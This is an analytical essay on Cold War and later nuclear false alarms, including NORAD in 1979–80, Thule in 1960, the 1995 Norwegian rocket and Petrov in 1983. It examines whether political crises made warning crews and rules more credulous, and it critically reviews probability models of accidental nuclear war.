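The next serious alarm involved actual Soviet missiles. On the night of March 14, 1980, less than three months after the invasion, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that bomber forces changed their readiness and the airborne command post began to roll. The officers ended the conference after five minutes because they had determined that the missiles would come down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If worse relations made crews more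 likely to see an attack, the effect lasted no longer than the conference. Odom noted that launches from this site were "not unusual". He thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference but that calling it had been prudent.

In June the faulty chip sent false missile counts to the command posts. Relations were worse than in November, yet PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many officers took this alarm less seriously. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had rejected it within minutes, again for reasons that were not political. The sensors had detected nothing, the displays did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

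During the June alarm, bomber crews started their engines and a threat assessment conference met, but neither action shows that the officers believed the alarm. The bomber command's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack, whatever he thought of it. The officer who called the conference did so to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. When the fault recurred on June 6, some bomber crews started their engines again, although a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reported that the officers had dealt with it without a threat assessment conference.

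The June alarms are weak evidence against the idea that general hostility between two countries makes crews more credulous. A display that jumps from two missiles to 200 looks less like an attack than a carefully written test scenario does. The officers had also been through the November false alarm and would have learned from it to suspect the computers. These two influences could have outweighed a real effect of political tension.

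### Three stories with uncertain evidence

On October 5, 1960, a new radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon and reported it as a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). U.S.-Soviet relations were bad at the time. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and a summit in Paris had collapsed soon afterward.

Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* tells a popular version of the story, in which Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Slemon called off the alert when he heard that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, since the Soviets would hardly bomb their own leader. Khrushchev was in New York that autumn, so the conversation could have happened, but Today I Found Out is an entertainment site,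 and neither Wright nor the National Security Archive mentions the exchange. The Archive, which published excerpts from a once-secret 1975 history of American warning systems, reports only that people quickly understood the alarm to be false.

Wright found that some accounts describe officers calmly checking the system, while others describe something close to panic. In one of the more alarming versions, from a 1973 book reproduced on the Danish site Det danske Fredsakademi, crews fuel missiles and put their fingers on buttons for twenty minutes. That version also mistakenly calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", the name of a communications network in Alaska, so its other details may also be unreliable.

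If Slemon did ask about Khrushchev, his inference would have been a good one, because a leader's presence in a likely target city is evidence against an attack. But relations were tense at the time, so the episode would not show that he dismissed the alarm because times were calm. He would have relied on one specific political fact that made an attack less likely despite the general state of relations. Averaging such facts into a single level of "tension" loses the information an officer would want.

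The Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995, seems at first to be a strong counterexample. Relations between Russia and the West were fairly good. In the standard story, Russian crews mistook a scientific rocket for an American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the terminal he could use to authorize a nuclear launch. On that account, Russian crews and leaders took an ambiguous signal very seriously despite the calm political background.

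Podvig doubts most of this. He accepts that the radar at Olenegorsk, in Russia's northwest, detected the rocket, and that the warning system probably generated an alarm that reached some command center in Moscow. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar operators had probably not received the notice, and the rocket was much larger than any previously fired from the site. The first press report claimed that Russian missile defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no such defenses in the region, and the news agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The day after the launch, Yeltsin announced that he had used his terminal. According to Podvig, no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed this, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin that day. Without Yeltsin's part, the incident is an alarm in a calm year, with no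 reliable information about how the crew read it.

Podvig also describes a Soviet alarm of January 13, 1978. A senior Communist Party official was visiting a warning radar in the Far East, and the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode to show him how it worked, without telling his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The Soviet Union and China were hostile but not in an acute crisis, so this might count as an alarm dismissed in calm. However, Podvig does not report why the command center canceled it. The officers may have thought a Chinese attack implausible, or somebody may have telephoned the radar site.

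In a related mistake in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Of about thirty command centers, one obeyed and the rest recognized an error. They all received the same order on the same day, so the state of Soviet-American relations cannot explain why they responded differently. If Western historians had learned only about the center that obeyed, the incident would look like evidence that the Soviet missile forces were credulous.

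### Scoring the cases

The table gives each alarm's setting, the first reading by the people handling it, and the evidence or event that ended the doubt.

| Alarm | Tension | First reading | Politics given as a reason? | What settled it | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opana, 1941 | High, but little felt by the crew | Friendly bombers | No | The attack | Against |
| Thule, 1960 | High | Disputed | Only in an unverified story | Probably technical checks | Cannot be scored |
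| Moorestown, 1962 | Extreme | Missile from Cuba | None known | No explosion | Fits, weakly |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | High, after a real attack | Torpedo attack | Recent attack and intelligence | Later review | Fits |
| Soviet radar, 1978 | Hostility without acute crisis | Unknown | None known | Call from army command center | Cannot be scored |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Moderate | Possible attack, doubted within a minute | No | Satellites and radars | Cannot be scored |
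| NORAD, March 1980 | Raised | Possible threat | No | Predicted impact point | Against, weakly |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Raised | Error, within minutes | No | Sensors and illogical data | Against, weakly |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Low | Disputed | None known | Disputed | Cannot be scored |

Two cases fit the pattern of alarms being dismissed in calm and believed in crisis, three count against it, and four cannot be classified either way. None of them is a well-documented case of a crew dismissing an alarm because relations were quiet, so the "calm" half of the claim has almost no support. Petrov, the officer best known for citing political expectations, dismissed an alarm during a tense month.

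The idea that alarms are believed in crisis fits these cases somewhat better if "crisis" means acute danger rather than general hostility. In 1980 the two superpowers were on bad terms, but NORAD's officers had no particular reason to expect missiles that night. The crews at Moorestown and in the Gulf of Tonkin expected a specific attack from a specific place, and they believed they saw it. Tyler expected a specific friendly flight and took the signal for that. Operators' expectations of what will appear on the screen in the next few hours may therefore matter more than the state of international relations. Three cases can suggest that idea, but we can't also use them to test it.

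Differences in how quickly operators could get independent evidence could also produce much the same pattern of belief and disbelief, whatever the political climate. The crews who quickly rejected alarms in 1979 and 1980 could check other sensors within a minute or so. Operators at Moorestown had no such check in time, and in the Gulf of Tonkin the contrary evidence arrived while the ships were maneuvering and firing.

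### What the record leaves out

Writers on nuclear risk often argue that one of these alarms would have ended worse in a crisis. Sagan suggested that serious tension in 1979 or 1980 might have made officials "jumpier" and led them to launch bombers, and Wright argued that tension could change how officers view ambiguous data. Both predictions are plausible, and Bayes' theorem gives a reason to expect an effect like this. But they concern events that did not happen, so the alarms are not evidence for them.

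Secrecy hides many past alarms. The public did not know of an American false alert on May 28, 1980, until 2012, when the National Security Archive published a memo that mentioned it. The Archive's collection does not establish whether significant incidents occurred in the years after the Cuban missile crisis, which include the American nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. On the Soviet side, Podvig found almost no documents about accidents.

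Officials also had reasons to describe their crews as skeptical. The day after the November 1979 alarm, Defense Department officials told reporters that nobody had thought it urgent enough to notify top officials, according to the press report in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). If Gates's story is about that night, a very senior official was told of the alarm and believed it. Brown's memo was partly meant to assure the president that the system worked. His account of the sensor evidence is probably right, but such a memo was unlikely to dwell on an officer who was convinced for a minute that war had started.

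Famous incidents are also a poor sample. Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* warns that its examples are only a fraction of the false alarms reported on the American side alone. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, and noted that experts disagree about how close they came. Lists like these overrepresent alarms that somebody believed, because alarms that crews dismissed at a glance rarely appear in memoirs. They probably also overrepresent alarms during crises, which historians study most closely. An apparent link between crisis and belief could therefore come partly from how people compiled the lists.

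A count of every alarm, including the unremarkable ones, would avoid this problem. Hart and Goldwater's figures come closest. In 1979 NORAD and the other command posts held 78 conferences on possible threats to North America, and two of these led to a threat assessment conference. In the first half of 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, they held 69, and again two went further. The share that went further was therefore 2.6% before the invasion and 2.9% after it. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, also lists a threat assessment conference on June 6, contrary to the White House memo. Counting it would raise the second figure to 4.3%.

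Conferences about possible threats rose from 6.5 to 11.5 a month, but routine conferences, which dealt with harmless events and changes to the sensors, rose faster, from about 129 to 360 a month. The share of all conferences that concerned a possible threat therefore fell from 4.8% to 3.1%. These figures don't suggest that crews became more ready to see an attack as relations worsened, but they can't rule it out either. Two serious cases in each period are too few to reveal even a doubling of the rate, and the totals don't show whether the signals in 1980 resembled those in 1979.

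## Do warning organizations demand less evidence in a crisis?

If a warning organization relaxes its rules of evidence in a crisis, it can raise more false alarms without any operator making a mistake. The fullest account of such rules covers NORAD in the late Cold War. Outside analysts wrote it from interviews and unclassified documents, so parts of it may be wrong.

### The American sequence

Barrett and colleagues describe the evidence NORAD's officers needed for each of the three conferences. A signal from one kind of sensor, usually an infrared satellite, was enough for a missile display conference. If a second kind, usually a ground radar, also detected a launch, the officers called a threat assessment conference, and NORAD stated high confidence if more than one radar confirmed the launch and low confidence otherwise. In normal times only a high-confidence assessment led to a missile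 attack conference, where the president would have to decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response.

Under the formal rules, a false alarm in calm times could reach the president only if satellites and radars both went wrong within the same few minutes. In practice, the officers had more freedom. In June 1980, one of them called a threat assessment conference to close an incident in which no sensor had detected anything.

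### Strategic warning as a third sensor

NORAD seems to have required less sensor evidence in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Bruce Blair's 1993 book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*. According to Blair, NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two of them justified high confidence. During a severe crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a positive indication from either the satellites or the radars would be enough.

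Blair also wrote that because NORAD worried about saboteurs and jamming, its officers would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. If both rules worked as he described, NORAD could have reached high confidence without any sensor detecting a missile. Blair presented the formula as a danger, but he does not describe an occasion in this passage when it misled anyone.

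Accepting less sensor evidence in a crisis can be reasonable because the prior probability of an attack is higher. In the worked example, the probability of an attack was 47% after one alarm in a crisis, but only 8% after alarms from two independent sensors in calm times. A rule that requires two sensors in calm times and one in a crisis could therefore require a higher posterior probability in the crisis. But 47% is too low to call "high confidence", and a president who has read the intelligence that raised the prior might count it a second time.

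Strategic intelligence also differs from a radar in how long it can stay positive. A radar can wrongly confirm a satellite's false alarm only if it fails at about the same time, but intelligence may indicate for weeks that war is likely, and throughout that period it will "confirm" every false alarm from any sensor. In a long crisis, the two-out-of-three formula therefore gives much less protection than dual phenomenology, which it resembles.

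Strategic intelligence may not be independent of the alarm it is used to check. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, describes a sequence in which one side raises its readiness while it checks a false alarm. The other side notices and raises its own readiness, which then seems to confirm the original alarm. Officers who treated this response as new intelligence would be counting a reaction to their own side's alert as evidence that the alarm was real.

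The rule about outages makes sense because an attacker would have good reason to blind the other side first. In a 1986 interview with Peace Magazine, the political scientist Michael Wallace said that a government whose satellites suddenly went blind in a crisis would assume an all-out attack was about to follow. But sensors also fail for ordinary reasons. Barrett and colleagues note that the outage rates Blair reported were similar to the rates of display conferences, which ran from dozens to hundreds a year, so a month-long crisis would probably include several ordinary failures. Blair's rule covered only unexplained outages, so whether a failure triggered it would depend largely on how quickly a technician could find the fault.

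### Soviet and Russian practice

Much less is public about Soviet and Russian rules, and the available descriptions are tentative. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book that Podvig edited and Barrett and colleagues quote, high alert in a crisis would probably move the battle management system from regular duty into a combat mode. The satellite signal might then play a smaller part than usual in activating Kazbek, the communication system for the leaders' orders, and the warning system could send a "missile attack" signal based on radar data alone.

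When it did so, however, the criteria for identifying a target might be stricter and the tracking time longer than for a launch that satellites had detected. These requirements partly make up for the missing satellite data. Longer tracking gives operators more chance to recognize a harmless object, which should raise the likelihood ratio of the radar's report. NORAD's formula, as Blair described it, had no such compensation.

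The book also says that Russian doctrine allowed leaders in a crisis to consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command system. That resembles NORAD's rule about outages, but it doesn't specify how an officer would tell a destroyed radar from one that had malfunctioned.

The effect of any warning rule on the chance of a launch depends on how leaders would have responded to a warning. Podvig argues that the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear detonations before launching. If so, a weaker standard of evidence in Moscow would have sped up preparations but led less directly to a launch.

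### From relaxed rules to a probability of war

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) tried to estimate how often relaxed rules would produce a dangerous false alarm. They argued that missiles with short flight times left almost no time for a decision unless a government adopted launch on warning. They also cited evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them to adopt it. They concluded that, under this policy, about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

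The data came from NORAD, which from 1977 to 1983 held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year on possible threats. Over the same period it held six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years and none in the others. The assumed length of a crisis came from the Cuban missile crisis, when the most intense period lasted 13 days and forces stayed on alert for 30.

At NORAD's average rate, the chance of at least one threat assessment conference in 30 days is about 7%. Wallace and colleagues estimated a much higher chance, largely because they also counted a display conference as serious if its cause was still unknown at the end of the time available. A crisis of 13 to 30 days would include about two to 21 display conferences in the United States alone.

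In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) had already objected that an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey called every display conference a false alarm, which was not how NORAD used the term. The number of conferences had risen partly because newer sensors were more sensitive and the Soviet Union was testing more missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also changed the criteria for holding one. She also thought it wrong to assume that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve an alarm, because people made the decisions throughout the system.

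These are good objections to the 50% figure, but not to the claim that launch on warning is riskier. Using her own model, Marsh found accidental war "not very probable" if the United States waited for stronger evidence of attack, and significantly more likely if it launched on warning.

Barrett and colleagues went further than Wallace and colleagues by estimating how often crises happen and by allowing for mistaken launches outside them. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, in this case an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. A launch happens only if an alarm is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, the alarm then moves up to a missile attack conference, and a leader decides to launch. The model multiplies the frequency of alarms by the probability of each later step, then adds the results for the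 different routes to a launch. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

In a crisis, their model accepts one kind of sensor instead of two. Like Wallace and colleagues, they also counted a display conference as a serious alarm if nobody had resolved it when the decision time ran out. They assumed that operators need about three and a half minutes on average to explain a false alarm, with many short delays and a few long ones. The probability that an alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is then e^(−w/3.5). Their most likely decision times for a crisis give these results:

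| Apparent attack | Country under threat | Decision time | Chance the alarm is still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles | Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles | United States | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles | Russia | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Apparent submarine attacks therefore produce most of the unresolved alarms. For simplicity, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the two countries' warning systems were equivalent except for these decision times, so they used NORAD's alarm counts for Russia as well.

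They put the most likely probability of a crisis at 2% a year, which amounts to counting Cuba as the only one in 50 years, and allowed anything from zero to 6%. Each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. The model produced the following annual probabilities of a mistaken launch:

| | Launch possible in calm and crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
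| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

These figures come from a preprint, but they match those in the journal's Russian translation of the published article by Barrett and colleagues. The means exceed the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks.

The means, unlike the medians, can be subtracted from each other, so crises account for 0.01 of the total of 0.02, or about half of the risk. The average inputs are a 2.7% chance of a crisis each year and a crisis length of 21.5 days, so crises fill only about 0.16% of the time, or 14 hours in an average year. An hour of crisis is therefore roughly 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The same figures imply about 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis. Both results are rough because the means have only one significant digit.

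### Where the factor of 600 comes from

Most of this ratio follows from the modelers' inputs, so it is weak evidence that crises distort judgment.

No leader is known to have faced a false alarm at the level of a missile attack conference during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues therefore drew the probability that a leader would launch from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which averages 50%. This is a conventional way to express ignorance, but it strongly affects the result. If the true probability were 1%, the contribution from crises would fall from 0.01 to 0.0002 a year, about 2% of the total risk. A crisis hour would then be about 13 times as dangerous as a calm one.

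The model includes one relevant case from calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, assuming that President Yeltsin considered a response and decided against it. That one case without a launch lowers the average probability of a launch from a half to a third. Leaders in the model are more likely to launch in a crisis only because the record contains such a case from calm times and none from a crisis. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin faced such a decision at all. Without that case, the average probability for calm times would also be 50%, and the part of the risk that comes from calm times would increase by half.

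The difference between a half and a third explains a factor of only 1.5. The remaining factor of about 400 comes mainly from the evidence rules, especially from treating unresolved display conferences as serious alarms. NORAD averaged fewer than one threat assessment conference a year but about 143 display conferences, so the relaxed rule makes far more alarms potentially dangerous. The model's results support this reading. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries moved their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, giving operators longer to explain an alarm, the median risk from crises fell from 0.003 to 0.0003.

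For calm periods, the model estimates the probability that a threat assessment conference will go further based on how many past conferences did not. When there have been fewer of these conferences, the estimated probability for each one is higher, so halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk.

Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the fact that no mistaken launch occurred between 1975 and 2012. A model with a mean rate above about 0.08 a year would fit those 37 years poorly, and theirs is well below that. But the check barely tests the crisis half of the model. They date the model's warning systems and procedures to about 1975, 13 years after the only crisis used in their main estimate. Soviet forces raised their alert in the early 1980s, but it is uncertain whether that should count as a comparable crisis.

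They also compared their median of 0.009 with an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who had put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year. The two figures are close, but they aren't independent, because the model takes its probability of a crisis from Hellman. He argues that even an order-of-magnitude estimate might help refine the debate, but the model is too uncertain to provide one. Its 90% range spans a factor of 350 with calm-time launches included and 5,000 without them.

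Barrett and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers. Their model is more useful for comparing rules. If a government accepts one sensor where it used to require two, or treats an unexplained alarm as a threat, the risk increases by an amount that depends on how many alarms there are and how quickly crews can explain them. This is true even if a crisis doesn't change how operators read their screens.

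### Today's rules

The United States and Russia still kept hundreds of nuclear weapons ready for rapid launch in 2016, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Its *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) describes a policy of launching after officials have detected and verified an attack. It is harder to establish how much verification officials would need and whether they would need less in a crisis.

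Official denials don't settle the question, because writers define "launch on warning" differently. In 1999 Bob Bell of the National Security Council said that the United States had no launch-on-warning strategy and never had, according to the commentary site Warrior Maven. Barrett and colleagues use the term only for a launch based on one kind of sensor and call a launch based on two kinds "launch under attack". An official could truthfully deny the first while keeping the second as an option. Barrett and colleagues also suspect that defense planners encourage some of the uncertainty to complicate an adversary's plans.

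The 2011 Strategic Command instruction lets crews drop the second release action in a crisis for theater missile reports. For an attack on the United States itself, public sources do not show whether strategic intelligence still counts as much as a radar, or whether NORAD would still treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

Blair's 2019 timeline complicates the comparison further. In it, officials may notify the president before any radar data arrives, and Blair does not limit this to crises. If the system now works this way, officials may need only one kind of sensor to notify the president on an ordinary day. A crisis would then change less than the model assumes, because the rule in calm periods would already be looser.

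Researchers cannot check any of this against recent experience. Barrett and colleagues reported that NORAD had released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so their 2013 model relied on counts about 30 years old. According to RAND, the United States does not appear to have its own consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

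## Why did Petrov disbelieve the alarm in a tense month?

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected an alarm of nuclear attack on September 26, 1983, is one of the few people who have explained in public how they judged such an alarm. He discussed his reasons in interviews over more than 15 years. His decision seems to contradict the idea that hostility makes crews more likely to believe alarms, because relations with the United States were very bad at the time. On September 1, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. According to the British policy institute Chatham House, Soviet intelligence had been gathering possible signs of an American first strike since 1981.

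### The night of September 26

Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the center south of Moscow that ran the warning satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the system's programs and worked regular shifts to stay familiar with it. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In a BBC interview, *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability "highest" and that he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds.

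By Petrov's account, the siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile, and then for a third, fourth and fifth, though Podvig puts the later detections a few minutes after the first. The computer changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". The alarm went automatically to the command center of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov then telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He reached that judgment less than five minutes after the alert began, according to a note that Peace Magazine printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001). He told the BBC that he felt relief 23 minutes after the call, because by then he would have known about any real strike.

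Soviet investigators eventually blamed sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out how that could have happened. The satellite watching the United States was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometers up, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. Any high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. As each cloud began to reflect, the computer would have counted another launch.

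The five reports therefore had a common cause, and an officer who counted them as independent confirmations would have greatly overestimated the danger. Chatham House states that Petrov also checked other satellites' readings and that they matched, which is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's position. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite over the Atlantic in 1984 so that it would always see the American missile fields from two very different angles. The Soviet Union probably had no such check in 1983.

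### What he said, and when

In 1999, 16 years after the alarm, Petrov told the Washington Post reporter David Hoffman, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." This is the best-known quotation from Hoffman's article, and Sweeney (2022) repeats it in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Petrov also told Hoffman that he had a funny feeling in his gut. The note in Peace Magazine, which draws on the same interview, describes his decision as largely a guess by someone who knew the system had flaws.

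Hoffman interviewed Petrov again in January 2006 and published a fuller account in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. Podvig, drawing on the book, writes that Petrov thought a sudden attack unlikely despite the tension, expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and knew that such a new system could raise false alarms. Russia Matters, which relies mainly on the same book, adds that the ground radars showed no sign of an attack.

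In 2013 Petrov gave the BBC a reason missing from those accounts. A detected launch had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer would confirm it, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under the conditions that night. He also said he was never sure the alarm was false and put the odds at 50-50.

Petrov gave contradictory accounts in two 2015 interviews. In one, quoted in Shuster (2017), *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, he said he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. In the other, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. If the first account is right, he may have rejected the alarm because of the harm a mistake would do,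 which concerns his decision threshold; if the second is right, he was judging the evidence.

He also told Shuster that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms. This seems to conflict with his distrust of it, but both could be true, since engineers often know best how far a system falls short of its design.

Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported anything. The BBC article first says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and Sweeney writes much the same. Further down, the BBC article says he called the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. The second version fits Podvig's reconstruction. If the alarm had already reached his superiors automatically, Petrov could only have told them how he interpreted it.

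Some of these discrepancies probably come from memory. By 2015 Petrov had been telling the story for years to people who knew how it had ended, many of whom considered him a hero. Retelling tends to turn a confused few minutes into a list of reasons. It would also tend to make him sound more certain, so his insistence on 50-50 is one of the more believable parts of his testimony, even if the number is only a figure of speech. A log written during the alarm would be much better evidence, but Petrov didn't write down the details at the time. Investigators pressed him hard about this, and the army later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook.

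### Which reasons concern politics?

The table sorts Petrov's reasons by the part of the calculation they affect. The system's reliability is also part of the likelihood ratio, but it has its own label because it would be the same in any political climate.

| Reason | Where it appears | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden attack was unlikely | Hoffman's book | Prior |
| Five missiles were too few | Hoffman, 1999 and book | Likelihood ratio |
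| All came from one base | Chatham House | Likelihood ratio |
| The picture showed no launch | Hoffman's book | Likelihood ratio |
| Radar showed no missiles | Hoffman's book; Associated Press, 2015 | Likelihood ratio, if radar could have seen them |
| The system was new and had flaws | Hoffman, 1999 and book | Reliability |
| The alert passed too many checks | BBC, 2013 | Reliability |
| A gut feeling | Hoffman, 1999 | Unclear |
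| He did not want to start a war | Shuster's 2015 interview; disowned to the Associated Press | Threshold |

Only the first reason is a judgment about how likely war was that night. The argument from the number of missiles relies on beliefs about American strategy, but Petrov could have made it whether relations were friendly or as tense as during the Cuban missile crisis.

An alarm can arouse suspicion by passing its checks too well. Chatham House reports that the console displayed a "3", the top reliability rating, which the system could not give in the conditions that night. If real launches seen in such conditions rarely earn the top rating, then that rating suggests a fault.

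Chatham House also supports Petrov's general distrust of the system by noting that 12 of the system's satellites had already failed. This support is weaker than it seems, because a dead satellite cannot detect a launch, so the failures mainly indicate that the system might miss an attack. Petrov's weeks of debugging the main computer, which Chatham House also mentions, gave him better grounds for suspecting a false alarm.

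The picture's value as evidence depends on what the crew could see. In Podvig's account, the visual check failed to confirm the launches, but in Chatham House's, poor weather prevented a visual check. A clear view without a rocket plume would have been strong evidence against an attack, while an obscured view would have been almost no evidence either way. The picture came from the same sensors as the alarm, so it was not independent in the way a radar is. However, the investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. A person looking at the picture could have caught that kind of error because they would not have relied on the software's processing.

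### How much are five missiles worth?

Petrov's best-known reason, that a real attack would not open with only five missiles, can be strong enough to offset the effect of a crisis. In the earlier worked example, a crisis raised the prior a thousandfold, which raised the posterior after one alarm from 0.09% to 47%. If only 1 attack in 1,000 would open with five missiles, while every false alarm looks like a handful of launches, the likelihood ratio falls from 9,000 to 9 and the posterior in the crisis returns to 0.09%. An officer who made these assumptions should trust a report of five missiles in a crisis no more than an ordinary alarm in a calm month.

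The estimate depends on how often a false alarm would look like five launches and how often a real attack would open with so few missiles. If only 1 in 10 false alarms looks like five launches, that number is unusual for a false alarm too, and the probability that an alarm like Petrov's is real during a crisis is about 0.9%. If every false alarm looks like five launches, but 1 attack in 20 might open with a few missiles, perhaps aimed at command posts, the probability is about 4%. Russia Matters reports that Soviet officers had heard repeatedly in briefings that an American attack would be massive, so Petrov had grounds for his belief. But those briefings came from his own side, and an American planner who knew of them could have chosen to open with a small strike.

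A real launch could also be accidental or unauthorized. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single launch, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it an accident. An alarm showing only five missiles was good evidence against a planned first strike but much weaker evidence against an unauthorized launch.

These figures don't fit well with Petrov's 50-50. If he had divided the odds by 1,000 because there were only five missiles and still ended at even odds, he would have been 99.9% sure of an attack before he considered the number. More likely, he gave the number much less weight than that, or by "50-50" he meant that he couldn't tell. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says he had a hunch after the first launch that the alarm was false, and held to it as four more appeared. In that case the small number cannot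 have caused his doubt, though it could have helped him keep it. Each minute the count stayed at five would also have made a massive attack less likely.

### Could the radars' silence count?

Petrov told the Associated Press that the absence of radar confirmation influenced him, since he trusted the ground radars more than the satellites. But the radars could not have detected a missile in the first minutes, because they stood around the edge of the Soviet Union and picked up warheads only once these had risen above the horizon. According to Forden and colleagues, the radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30. An American land-based missile would therefore have been in flight for about 15 minutes before a radar could detect it.

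If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming, so their silence should not have changed his belief. Russia Matters gives him ten minutes to decide, which is still too early for the radars to have detected missiles. After about fifteen minutes, continued silence would have been strong evidence that he was right, and he might later have remembered that reassurance as one of his reasons. He may also have mistaken the early silence for evidence on the night itself.

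The BBC interview gives a different version, in which "satellite radar operators" who were also watching American missile forces told Petrov they had registered nothing. Radars of the kind Forden and colleagues describe could not have seen a launch in Montana. The phrase may be a confused description of the people looking at the satellite's picture, in which case their report would have been evidence against a launch, but the published interviews are not enough to settle this.

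### Would anyone have launched?

In the standard account, Petrov's judgment prevented a nuclear war. According to the BBC article, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if he had confirmed the attack, and Shuster writes that Soviet leaders would have launched while the American missiles were still in the air.

Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain without Petrov's approval, and other alarms had reached the General Staff fairly regularly. In March 1979, for example, the warning system processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real, and nobody began the retaliation procedure. Podvig found no evidence that the higher command centers were ready to accept the 1983 alarm as real or that the General Staff was considering acting on it. If the General Staff had acted, it could at most have obtained the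 preliminary command, which is not a launch order.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on strategic forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Podvig believes it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Sunlight on clouds could not have met either condition.

This argument is strong on what Soviet procedures allowed but weaker on what individuals would have done. In an essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig called it "certain" that someone would have recognized the alarm as false. In his 2025 paper he called it "likely", which is easier to defend. He also concedes in the 2022 essay that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack. Neither Podvig nor Dvorkin cites a record of what the General Staff's duty officers thought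 that night. The best clue is from Forden and colleagues, who infer from Petrov's recollections that the General Staff was calling him for more information. Those calls would suggest that the duty officers had not yet made up their minds.

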